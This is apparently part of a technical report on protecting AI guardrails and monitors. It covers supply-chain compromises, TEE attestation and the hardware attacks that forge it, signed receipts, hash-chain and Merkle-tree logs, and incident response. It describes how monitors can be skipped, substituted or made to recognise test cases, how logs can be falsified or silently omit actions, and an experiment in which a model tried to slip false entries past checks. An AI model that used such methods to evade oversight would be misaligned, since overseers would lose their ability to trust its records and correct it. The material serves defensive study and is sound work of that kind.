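Provenance gives the user facts about a package, but the user still has to decide which facts are acceptable. The billing company might accept its guardrail only if a named build service built it from the main branch of a named repository. Without such a policy, the company's software might check only that the package has a valid signature.

That policy would have accepted the TanStack packages, since the repository, service and branch were all correct. SLSA suggests two additions, one of which is evidence about the source code, such as whether anyone reviewed a change before the project accepted it. This would make it harder to slip malicious code into the repository, but TanStack's attacker didn't need to do that.

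Another defense is to watch how releases happen. Both pipeline runs that published malicious TanStack packages failed, because a test found a problem after the packages had gone out. According to SLSA, an alert for any package published during a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes. Ordinary provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded.

Few companies can check all this evidence for every package they use. SLSA allows a trusted verifier to do the checks and publish one signed summary. This makes strict policies practical for small companies, but a mistake by the verifier would affect everyone who relies on it.

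### Independent rebuilding

Someone outside the project can rebuild the package from the same source code on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file, the two results should match. A difference shows that something other than the source affected one of the builds. Even if the build isn't reproducible, a company can use the rebuilt version to avoid any contamination in the original pipeline.

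Rebuilding from source would have helped against Trivy 0.69.4. GitHub lists copies that users built from source as safe, because the malicious code was never in the project's main branch. Chainguard, which rebuilds open-source software, reports in *Secure-by-default* that its own Trivy images were unaffected. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its report is consistent with GitHub's account.

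The published accounts suggest that provenance checks and rebuilding would have caught different attacks:

| Malicious release | Check that provenance names the expected source and builder | Rebuild from the main source code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Might have passed, because the project's own release pipeline built it | Would have avoided it |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | Should have failed, because the attacker uploaded them directly with a stolen login | Would have avoided them |
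| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Should have failed, if LiteLLM had normally published provenance and the user required it | Would have avoided them |
| TanStack packages | Passed | Would have avoided the contaminated files |

Rebuilding does not help if the source code itself is malicious, because an honest rebuilder would reproduce the back door. Rebuilding also takes work, so a small monitoring project may have nobody to rebuild it, and the billing company would probably rebuild only its most important monitors or pay someone to do it.

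### Pinning versions and waiting to update

A company can also keep out new code until it decides to accept it by pinning each package, which means recording exactly which version to install. A version number or tag is not enough, because someone can move a tag to different code, as happened with trivy-action. Pinning by digest prevents this, since any change to the code produces a different digest. Trivy images that users had pinned by digest were safe throughout the attack.

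GitHub's "Immutable" badge can also be misleading. Aqua Security reports that it appeared beside the malicious tags, possibly because the attacker had locked them after moving them. The company advises relying on full digests instead.

Pinning also has to cover everything the pinned package loads. GitHub describes users who had pinned trivy-action to a safe version from before April 9, 2025. That version loaded setup-trivy by its tag, so it still fetched malicious code during the attack. PyPI recommends lock files, which list every package an application needs with its digest. A file that lists only names and versions does not provide this protection.

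Pinned software eventually has to be updated, and the new version may be malicious. If the billing company had updated its gateway while the malicious version of LiteLLM was available on March 24, it would have pinned that version. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a rule against installing anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided the LiteLLM and guardrails-ai releases, because PyPI quarantined both within hours. It might not have helped with trivy-action, because the attacker gave new code the labels of old versions.

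Cooldowns delay urgent security fixes. PyPI notes that two popular update tools skip the waiting period for security updates by default. This is sensible, but the company must then check that an announcement of a security fix is genuine. If everyone waits, malware may also be found later. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and some of those might have come later if fewer people had installed the new version right away. Researchers who scan new packages automatically would still find many malicious packages, though probably not malware written to activate only after the cooldown ends.

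A guardrail may need new rules far more often than new code. The company can deliver the rules separately, as signed policy bundles, and apply the longer delay only to the code. It could then block a new kind of attack without accepting untested code.

### Giving monitors less to steal

Any of these checks can fail, so the billing company should also limit what a corrupted monitor could steal. CERT-EU recommends restricting build pipelines' access to cloud credentials and watching for unexpected outbound connections. The company could run its security scanner, Trivy, in a separate step that has the code but no passwords, and publish its software in a later step that doesn't run the scanner. A malicious version of Trivy would then have no passwords to steal.

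A gateway is harder to protect this way because it needs credentials to contact the model provider. Federation can replace its permanent keys with short-lived tokens, and a network policy can limit its connections to the provider and the company's own monitors. The LiteLLM malware sent its data to an unfamiliar address, so such a policy would probably have blocked the transfer. The policy would not stop malware that changed verdicts inside the gateway, since that needs no outside connection.

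To guard against that danger, the company should run a few known test cases after every update and compare the answers with the previous version's. If the new guardrail approves text that the old one refused, the company should find out why before the guardrail handles real traffic. These tests would catch a crude change to the rules, but an attacker could write malware that recognises the tests or acts only on one particular request. The company would then depend on having installed the right code, and on attestation of the running code to show that the machine had loaded it.

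## Proving that a declared monitor ran

A company can check which guardrail code its own servers loaded, but it can't inspect anyone else's. Suppose the billing company's coding agent gets tax advice from an outside agent whose developer advertises that an open-source guardrail checks every answer. The developer could skip the guardrail to save money, or weaken it to avoid refusals, and the answers might look the same. A certificate would show only that the answers came from the developer's service. Build provenance would show where the guardrail package came from, but not whether the service runs it.

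Remote attestation can supply the missing evidence if the guardrail runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a TEE is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Examples include Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nitro Enclaves from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

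The isolation matters because the developer controls the rest of the machine. SPIRE's workload attestation relies on information from the operating system, which a dishonest developer could alter.

### From a loaded program to a signed reply

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply remote attestation to guardrails. They put the guardrail inside a public program, *f*, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The agent itself stays private, since its instructions may be a trade secret. For the tax agent, an exchange would go as follows:

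1. The developer starts *f* in a TEE, which computes a digest of the code as it loads. This digest is the measurement, *m*.
2. The developer loads the private agent into *f* as a secret input, *s*. The measurement does not cover it.
3. The coding agent sends a question, *x*. The program runs the tax agent, applies the guardrail and produces a reply, *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
4. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), a digest of the question and the reply together, and requests an attestation document from the TEE.
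5. The TEE puts *m* and *d* in the document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot read.
6. The billing company receives the reply and the document, and checks the signature, *m* and *d*.

To learn what *m* should be, the company can build *f* from its published source code and compute the digest itself. This works only if the build is reproducible.

| Check | Substitution that it catches |
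|---|---|
| The signature leads, through a chain of certificates, to the platform's published root certificate | A document that the developer forged, or altered after the TEE signed it |
| *m* matches the published program | A weakened guardrail, or a program that skips the guardrail |
| *d* matches the question and the reply | A reply that the program did not produce, or one that it gave to another question |

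The checks depend on each other. A program can put any value in *d*, so a matching *d* is meaningful only if *m* shows that the program was *f*, whose source code shows how it computes *d*.

A genuine document can also be old. The format described in AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* includes a timestamp and an optional nonce, a one-time number that the verifier supplies. Reusing an old document might do little harm if it covers the definition of a tax term, but an approval to deploy should work only once, so the billing company should send a new nonce with each approval request.

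AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists several measurements of an enclave, with separate digests for the whole software image, the operating-system kernel, the application, the surrounding machine and the certificate that signed the image. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) recommends checking the kernel and application digests as well as the whole-image digest, and getting AWS's root certificate from a trusted source.

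If a verifier accepts only one exact image, every update changes the expected value, which is also the drawback of using an image digest in a SPIRE entry. The verifier can instead accept any image whose signature validates against a particular certificate, but then whoever holds the signing key can replace the guardrail without the verifier detecting it.

Attestation can also control access to keys. AWS's key management service can refuse to decrypt data unless the request comes from an enclave with the expected measurements. The billing company could protect its policy engine's signing key this way. A policy engine with an altered image might start, but it could not get the key it needs to sign verdicts.

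### Testing Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues consider a negligent or malicious developer who skips the advertised guardrail, misconfigures it or runs a modified version. They assume that AWS measures the code correctly and protects its signing keys. They do not try to hide users' questions from the developer.

They tested with an OpenClaw agent in a Nitro enclave, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. The agent could reach a model only through a proxy inside the enclave, so the proxy could apply a guardrail to every input, tool call and output. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

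They then simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What they changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | *m* | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | *d* | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the implementation works as designed. They do not show whether it would resist a determined attacker, because any change to a file changes its digest, and the tests did not include attacks on the enclave.

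The researchers also ran the agent as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users could request an attestation document during a chat. In this version, *d* did not include the user's question. A developer could therefore take a genuine "Yes, you can deduct that" and present it as the answer to a different question. The billing company should require a document with every reply, and *d* should include the question.

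The TEE made each step slower:

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Reply to a prompt from the safety dataset | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Creating the attestation document took another 98 ms and verifying it took 5 ms. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are only approximate. With Llama Guard, the total delay was about one second per exchange, or 50 seconds over a repair with 50 exchanges, which is tolerable for a coding agent.

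The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that could run OpenClaw. Most of the difference comes from the memory a Nitro enclave needs to hold the guardrail's whole software environment. The two machines would cost about $1,680 and $90 a year. A company could easily afford the enclave machine for one important monitor, but a developer with hundreds of small agents might not be able to afford one for each.

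### What a valid document leaves open

A guardrail can run as advertised and still miss harmful text. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual items. The unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 missed could all have come with valid attestation documents. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

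Their method also requires the guardrail's code to be public, so a malicious developer can study it and build an agent whose harmful answers get past it. They give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly. Such testing would help with accidental weaknesses, but a widely used guardrail also gives attackers more reason to study it.

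A measurement identifies the code that the TEE loaded, but the program around the guardrail may have bugs. If a bug let the private agent run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail and *m* would still match. Jin and colleagues propose letting the developer supply only text instructions, not executable code. That suits a tax agent, but the billing company's coding agent has to run commands. The company could instead run the guardrail alone in an enclave, keep the coding agent outside, and have the runtime refuse any tool call that lacks a matching document.

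A less obvious gap is that, in the tests, the attestation document did not cover the model that did the judging. Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service rather than in the enclave, and the attested program sent it text and acted on the answer. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

Attestation may also fail to show which machine the user has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. Sardar's team found that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems including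 Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

For a guardrail, such a diversion would mainly threaten the privacy of the text. It could expose a customer's invoices, but the attacker could not pass off a false verdict without a valid document containing the right *m* and *d*. This is a reason to attest each verdict instead of only the connection.

### Attacks on the hardware

All this evidence depends on the TEE keeping its keys and measurements safe. Since October 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can break that protection. The first attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. A third, TEE.fail, defeated the latest Intel and AMD products. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, because that attestation relies on the Intel and AMD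 protections.

Neither chip maker accepted this as a failure of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

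In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the attack most relevant to monitors. An attacker who controls a server's software and has brief physical access can forge attestation on Intel TDX, so the attacker's own virtual machine can pass as a trusted one. The parts for the device used in the attack cost $159. In the tax example, the signature would be genuine and *m* would match, but the guardrail might be missing.

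Attackers do not always need physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that also lets a malicious hypervisor forge valid attestation reports. This is serious because SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor.

The danger depends on who owns the hardware. A tax agent's developer who owns the server can open it and control its hypervisor, which a developer renting a cloud server normally can't do. In this threat model, the developer is also the one with a reason to cheat, so the billing company should give much less weight to an attestation from a developer's own server than to one from a large cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that data centre insiders, people who handle hardware in transit and governments with legal powers could also get physical access.

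The published attacks target Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, not the Nitro system that Jin and colleagues used. But Nitro's root of trust is Amazon's own hypervisor, so its attestation can't protect a user against Amazon. Trail of Bits advises users to treat AWS as a "centralized point of trust". Trusting AWS is reasonable for a company that already runs its billing software there and wants evidence about the tax agent's developer.

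### Signed receipts

A company that trusts its own runtime may not need special hardware. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a system in which the runtime carries out each tool call and signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time and digests of the input and output. The language model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a security scan it falsely claims to have run.

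The system uses the same secret key to sign and verify receipts, so anyone who can verify a receipt could also forge one. That may be acceptable within one company, but the receipts would not convince an outsider.

In the AgentBound framework, described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent signs a receipt for its proposed action, and then an enforcement service signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the decision together. The receipt includes the version number and digest of the policy that applied, so an investigator could tell whether the policy engine approved a deployment under the current rules or last month's. Any later change to the receipt would invalidate the signatures.

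In both systems, a dishonest operator can sign a false receipt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) rejects receipts as proof of what a model provider ran, because they come from the party that users want to check. The tax agent's developer could sign a statement that the guardrail ran even if it didn't. A TEE helps by keeping the signing key from the developer.

### Proving which model answered

The billing company may want evidence that the classifier behind its guardrail is the advertised one. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model that misses more. A model card, a developer's description of a model, doesn't rule this out. Otsuka and colleagues note that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

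One option is attested inference, which runs the model itself in a TEE. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's H100, a GPU with keys fused into it at manufacture. The GPU checks that its own firmware is signed and produces an attestation report, which a TEE on the server's main processor verifies. Breaking the main processor's TEE can therefore undermine the GPU's report, as TEE.fail showed.

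Customers of the large AI services mostly can't get this evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Google and Amazon both sell TEEs for general computing, but that neither Google's Gemini service nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers run a model in one through its ordinary interface. *FlashProve-Next* adds that GPU attestation doesn't cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. A company that wants an attested classifier may have to rent a suitable GPU and run the model itself.

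With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each output, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model generated that output from the input. The proof keeps the weights secret, and the customer can check it without running the model.

The obstacle is cost. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, one per step, so a 2,000-token answer would take

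803 × 2,000 ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or over 18 days.

Newer systems are much faster, partly because some prove a whole sequence at once instead of each token separately (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). *FlashProve-Next* describes FlashProve as the most efficient known system. Its proving time per GPU is about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU deployment needs to process a prompt, which is still too slow for a guardrail that has to approve each message before the agent continues.

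According to *FlashProve-Next*, these systems prove a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic. On long texts, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, that version can give a different result from the version the provider ran. An honest provider then can't produce a proof, and a pipeline that fails closed would block a legitimate verdict.

Proofs are more practical for small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for models that work on tabular data, with verification taking 135 to 327 ms. A simple monitor that scores transactions from a few numbers might use such proofs now, but a language-model guardrail could not.

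Statistical proofs gain speed by giving only a probabilistic guarantee. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method designed to catch a provider who substitutes a cheaper model or one without safety training. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance and then, for each answer, to the internal activity that produced it. If a different model gives sufficiently different answers, its internal activity should differ measurably too. The extra work takes only milliseconds.

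If the company has a copy of the model, it can also rerun some of the requests. The results may differ slightly from the originals even if nobody cheated, so the company has to decide how much difference to tolerate. *DiFR* addresses this problem of differing results.

| Method | What it can establish | What the verifier still has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation of the guardrail program | A known program produced this reply | The chip maker or cloud provider, the program, and any outside model it calls | About 25% to 38% more time, and a larger machine |
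| Attested inference | A known model produced this output | The makers of the GPU and main processor, and whoever has physical access | Suitable hardware, which few AI services offer to customers |
| Signed receipt | The key's holder recorded this action, and nobody has altered the record | Whoever controls the signing key | A signature for each action |
| Statistical proof | The committed model probably produced this output | The assumption that other models behave differently inside | Milliseconds |
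| Zero-knowledge proof | A simplified version of the committed model produced this output | The proof system and its software | Under a second for small models, far more for language models |
| Rerunning a sample | The advertised model gives similar answers to the sampled requests | Whoever reruns them | A second run of the model for each sampled request |

### Checking every verdict or only a sample

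Sampling is cheap, but it works better against habitual cheating than against a single false approval. Suppose the billing company rents a classifier and checks a random 1% of its verdicts. If the provider has used the wrong model for *k* verdicts, and each check would reveal the substitution, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of detection is about 63% for 100 verdicts and over 99% for 500. A provider who replaced the classifier to save money would soon be caught. But someone who corrupted only the verdict on one production deployment would have a 1% chance of being caught.

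The company should therefore sample routine messages and require evidence for every verdict on a hard-to-reverse action. Deployments are rare enough that a delay of a second or two would hardly matter. For deployments, the company could run an open-source classifier and the guardrail program together in attested hardware, so that no outside model decides the verdict. The deployment service, which the agent can call but not modify, should itself check the attestation document and refuse a deployment without one.

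## Records that reveal a false or missing monitor

The billing company will demand an attestation document only for its riskiest actions. For all other actions, it has to check its records to find out whether a monitor was false or missing, but an intruder could change the records that many agents keep. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents log to a plain structured text file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. In their tests, an attacker could tamper with the log files of every agent except Nanobot, or three of the four.

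Operating systems often make logs append-only, so ordinary programs can add entries but not change old ones. An administrator can lift that restriction. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes, even those made by an administrator, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry gets a digest that covers both the entry and the previous digest:

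hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose entry 500 records that the policy engine refused a deployment, and somebody changes the refusal to an approval. This changes the digest h₅₀₀ and every digest after it, so a reader who noted the latest digest before the edit will find that it no longer matches.

A reader without an earlier digest is less safe, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every digest. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including changed, deleted and reordered entries, and detected all 500 attempts. This result is mathematically expected as long as the attacker lacks the key. None of the five attacks removed entries from the end of the log, and a chain shortened this way still verifies. A copy of the latest digest and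 entry count, stored elsewhere, would reveal both this kind of removal and a rewrite by somebody with the key.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain is slow because a reader has to work through every entry between the one in question and the latest digest. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event's presence in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, whereas their own design needed 3 KB.

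The log uses a Merkle tree. Its software computes a digest of each entry, hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, and repeats this until one digest is left. This last digest, called the root, depends on every entry.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, works the same way. Certificate authorities sometimes issue a certificate for a website to the wrong party, and a public log lets the site's owner notice. The specification, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, includes an example with seven entries. An auditor who has the root can check that the fourth entry is in the log as follows:

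1. Hash the fourth entry.
2. Combine the result with the digest of the third entry, which gives the digest of entries 3 and 4.
3. Combine that with the digest of entries 1 and 2, which gives the digest of entries 1 to 4.
4. Combine that with the digest of entries 5 to 7. The result should equal the root.

This is an inclusion proof, and the log has to supply only three digests for it. Each further digest doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. A log of 1,048,576 entries, which is 2²⁰, therefore needs 20 digests. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes up

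20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changing its earlier entries. When the example log had four entries, its root was the digest of entries 1 to 4. The auditor combines this old root with the digest of entries 5 to 7 and should get the new root. If somebody had altered one of the first four entries, the result would not match the new root. Other sizes need more digests, but a log of *n* entries never needs more than log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one. For the log of about a million entries, the limit is 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

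Recording speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while a system that handles 10 million agent requests a year averages about one every three seconds.

Inclusion proofs can also expose a false log store that accepts every record and keeps none. In Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. If the log can't later prove that it contains the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against it. The billing company's gateway could collect such timestamps and regularly request proofs. It should request the entries too, since a log store could keep the digests and throw away the text. Tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks, which is why Crosby and Wallach treat frequent auditing as part of the design.

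The company could apply the same idea to names by having its identity server log every certificate it issues. The team that runs the guardrail could then watch the log for unexpected certificates in the guardrail's name. Somebody who controlled the server could issue a certificate without logging it, so the gateway would also have to refuse certificates that came without proof of inclusion in the log.

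### Entries that are missing or false

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever its writer puts in, including false entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's runtime and made the runtime falsify its own log. In 14 runs the runtime left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

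Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing an agent's log can't show that the log is complete. Suppose the log shows two deployments, both approved. The agent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without approval and not logged it. The log is identical in both cases, and so are its signatures and digests. Any rule that uses only this log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't establish that somebody approved every deployment.

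Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the runtime rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified software with one model and found that the logs from 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls, with nothing to indicate a gap.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for better records. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each log, altered or clean, was genuine:

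| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

These alterations were subtle because the researchers had refined them until a strong model couldn't tell which copy in a pair was altered. But someone covering up a bad deployment would presumably take similar care, so a monitor that reads only an agent's own log could miss much of what they changed.

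### Outside witnesses

Even an honest writer's entries can disappear if the log's operator is dishonest. The operator could show investigators a copy of the log that omits a deployment, while the engineers who made that deployment see a copy that includes it. Each log would have its own root and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat Certificate Transparency's checks this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

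The engineers and investigators would discover the deception if they compared roots covering the same number of entries. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever adds an event to send the new signed root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that when an organisation runs the log of its own activity, others still have to trust the operator. It proposes recording digests on a blockchain, but an outside auditor or a public timestamping service would be simpler for the billing company. At one 32-byte root an hour, the company would send about 280 KB a year.

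Because roots go out hourly, the operator can still change an entry from 10:20 without contradicting the 10:00 root. Sending a new root immediately after each production deployment would close this gap for the most important entries.

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in their company's product, which keeps a signed, hash-linked record of decisions about agents' actions. An operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. Customers can guard against this by exporting the records and verifying them with an independent tool, because an earlier export would not match the rewritten history. An export must also state the period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine completeness, it should report the export as incomplete,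 which Oswal and Cadeddu got wrong at first and had to fix.

A company can also check its records of model calls against the model provider's copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' records byte for byte. The billing company could check its gateway's records this way if its provider keeps copies and lets customers retrieve them.

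### Matching actions with verdicts

To find entries that the agent's runtime left out of its log, the company needs a second record that the runtime doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept such a record from outside the runtime, logging every exchange with the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Software then compared the two records. Anything found only in the outside record had been left out of the runtime's log, and anything found only in the runtime's log had been invented or altered.

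In a test on 84 runs, using rules the researchers had set beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but the original rules also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. Further exemptions cut the number of clean logs flagged to one. A company should expect to tune the rules for each log format before it can rely on the alerts. The runs were also short, at most seven minutes each.

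The researchers then gave the rules to a model and asked it to get false entries past them. The model found one gap. After the researchers closed it, the model failed in all 50 attempts.

The billing company already has several separate writers. Its gateway records requests to the model, its policy engine records verdicts, and its deployment service records deployments. Each deployment should match exactly one approval with the same code digest. The mismatches point to different faults:

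- If a deployment has no approval, either something bypassed the policy engine or a record is missing.
- If two deployments share one approval, somebody reused it.
- If the digests differ, the code changed after the review.
- An approval without a deployment is often harmless, since the agent may have stopped first. It can also mean that the deployment service's record is incomplete.

The comparison should include the name of the monitor that gave each verdict. Otherwise a test guardrail that approves everything would produce a perfect match.

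Zhao works through an invented example of such matching. A firm's agent may email an attachment outside the firm only if a person has already approved that recipient and that file. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a log.

| Email | What the logs contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on the recipient and the file, and the approval came first | Follows the rule |
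| Second | The agent logged a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the approval server has no approval | Breaks the rule |
| Third | The agent's entry names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The mail gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log doesn't mention it | Undecidable |

The second email alone disproves the claim that a person approves every such message. Proving the claim would require a complete outside record of those messages. The fourth email remains unresolved because a person may have used the same account. Many companies would have this problem, since Otsuka and colleagues found that shared keys are common among agents. When a log is lost, Zhao advises auditors to report a fault in record-keeping and leave the verdict open. For the billing company, an undecidable deployment is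 a reason to review the code again.

### Other routine checks

Matching can't reveal a guardrail that handles every request and approves too much, so the company needs other checks as well.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare running components with the approved list | An unknown monitor, an absent one, or one started from the wrong image | A monitor that somebody altered in memory, or one that runs but receives no traffic |
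| Alert on changes to monitors' rules, routes and addresses | A new exception, a redirected route, a deleted check | Settings that were wrong from the start, and changes by somebody who also controls the alerts |
| Match actions with verdicts | A skipped monitor, a reused approval, a call that changed after review | Bad verdicts from the right monitor, and actions that left no outside record |
| Send harmless test cases with known verdicts | A monitor that approves everything, or has lost its rules | A monitor that misjudges only certain requests, or recognises the tests |

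A list of components is hard to keep accurate. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend comparing claims from several sources, such as code, deployment records and issued credentials, to find disagreements. Code for an agent that nobody deployed is no problem, but a running program with a credential and no matching code needs an explanation. For monitors, the comparison would include the signed list, the identity server's registration entries and the programs that are running. If a guardrail is listed and registered but not running, any requests still getting through are unchecked.

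Alerts on changes are the fastest of these checks because they can arrive before the next request. They work only if someone who didn't make the change reads the alert and compares the change with an approved work order.

For the test cases, the company could send the guardrail a message with a made-up password that it should refuse, and an ordinary message that it should allow. Both are necessary, since a guardrail that refused everything would pass the first test. The messages have to travel the normal route through the gateway, or they would reveal nothing about whether real traffic reaches the guardrail. Tests are weak against rare errors. If a guardrail wrongly approved a random one in a thousand forbidden messages, the chance that 100 tests would all miss it is

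0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

The matching software needs tests too, because software that never raises an alarm may be broken. Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean logs with the outside records of the wrong runs, and their software flagged every mismatch. The billing company could run a similar test by adding a fictitious deployment to a copy of its records and checking that an alert follows.

### Removing a rogue monitor

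Suppose one of these checks reveals that the guardrail has been running altered code. The order of the response matters, because a half-removed intruder can undo the repair:

1. **Isolate it.** Cut the guardrail's network connections, but save its memory and disk for investigators. The company's failure policy now applies, so the gateway holds any text that is about to leave the company.
2. **Revoke its identity.** Delete its registration entry, take it off the signed list, and make the gateway refuse its current certificate. A short-lived certificate would expire anyway, but perhaps not for another hour.
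3. **Replace every credential it could reach.** Cancel the old ones first, since Trivy's attacker came back through credentials that were still valid.
4. **Rebuild it from a trusted source.** Use a new machine and an image with a known good digest, then run the test cases before sending it real traffic.
5. **Re-examine its decisions.** Start from the last time that reliable evidence showed the guardrail was genuine, which may be long before the first alert.

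Oswal and Cadeddu's system has a kill switch that could speed up the second step. The system checks the switch whenever an agent requests permission, so a revoked agent loses its authority at its next action. A company could do the same for monitors by having the gateway check the switch before it accepts a verdict. The check has to be fast because it delays every request.

At 10 million requests a year, five days of exposure means re-examining about 137,000 requests. Software can send them all to the rebuilt guardrail and list those that get a different verdict, while people review the deployments and anything else that is hard to reverse. If the rogue component was the policy engine, the company should also cancel any unused approvals.

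The company can't rely on records that the rogue monitor wrote, so it has to reconstruct events from the records of the gateway, the deployment service and the outside witnesses. Its own redactor may also have removed the evidence, because a request with its passwords blanked out can't show whether the guardrail should have stopped it. Replacing each secret with a label, such as "production password", would keep the log safe to store and still let an investigator see what the guardrail missed.

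### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act has the most specific legal rules on AI logs among those discussed here, but they don't apply yet. The main rule, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must record the times of each use and who verified the results.

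The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed both articles. According to the law firm Steptoe, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The billing company's coding agent probably falls into neither group.

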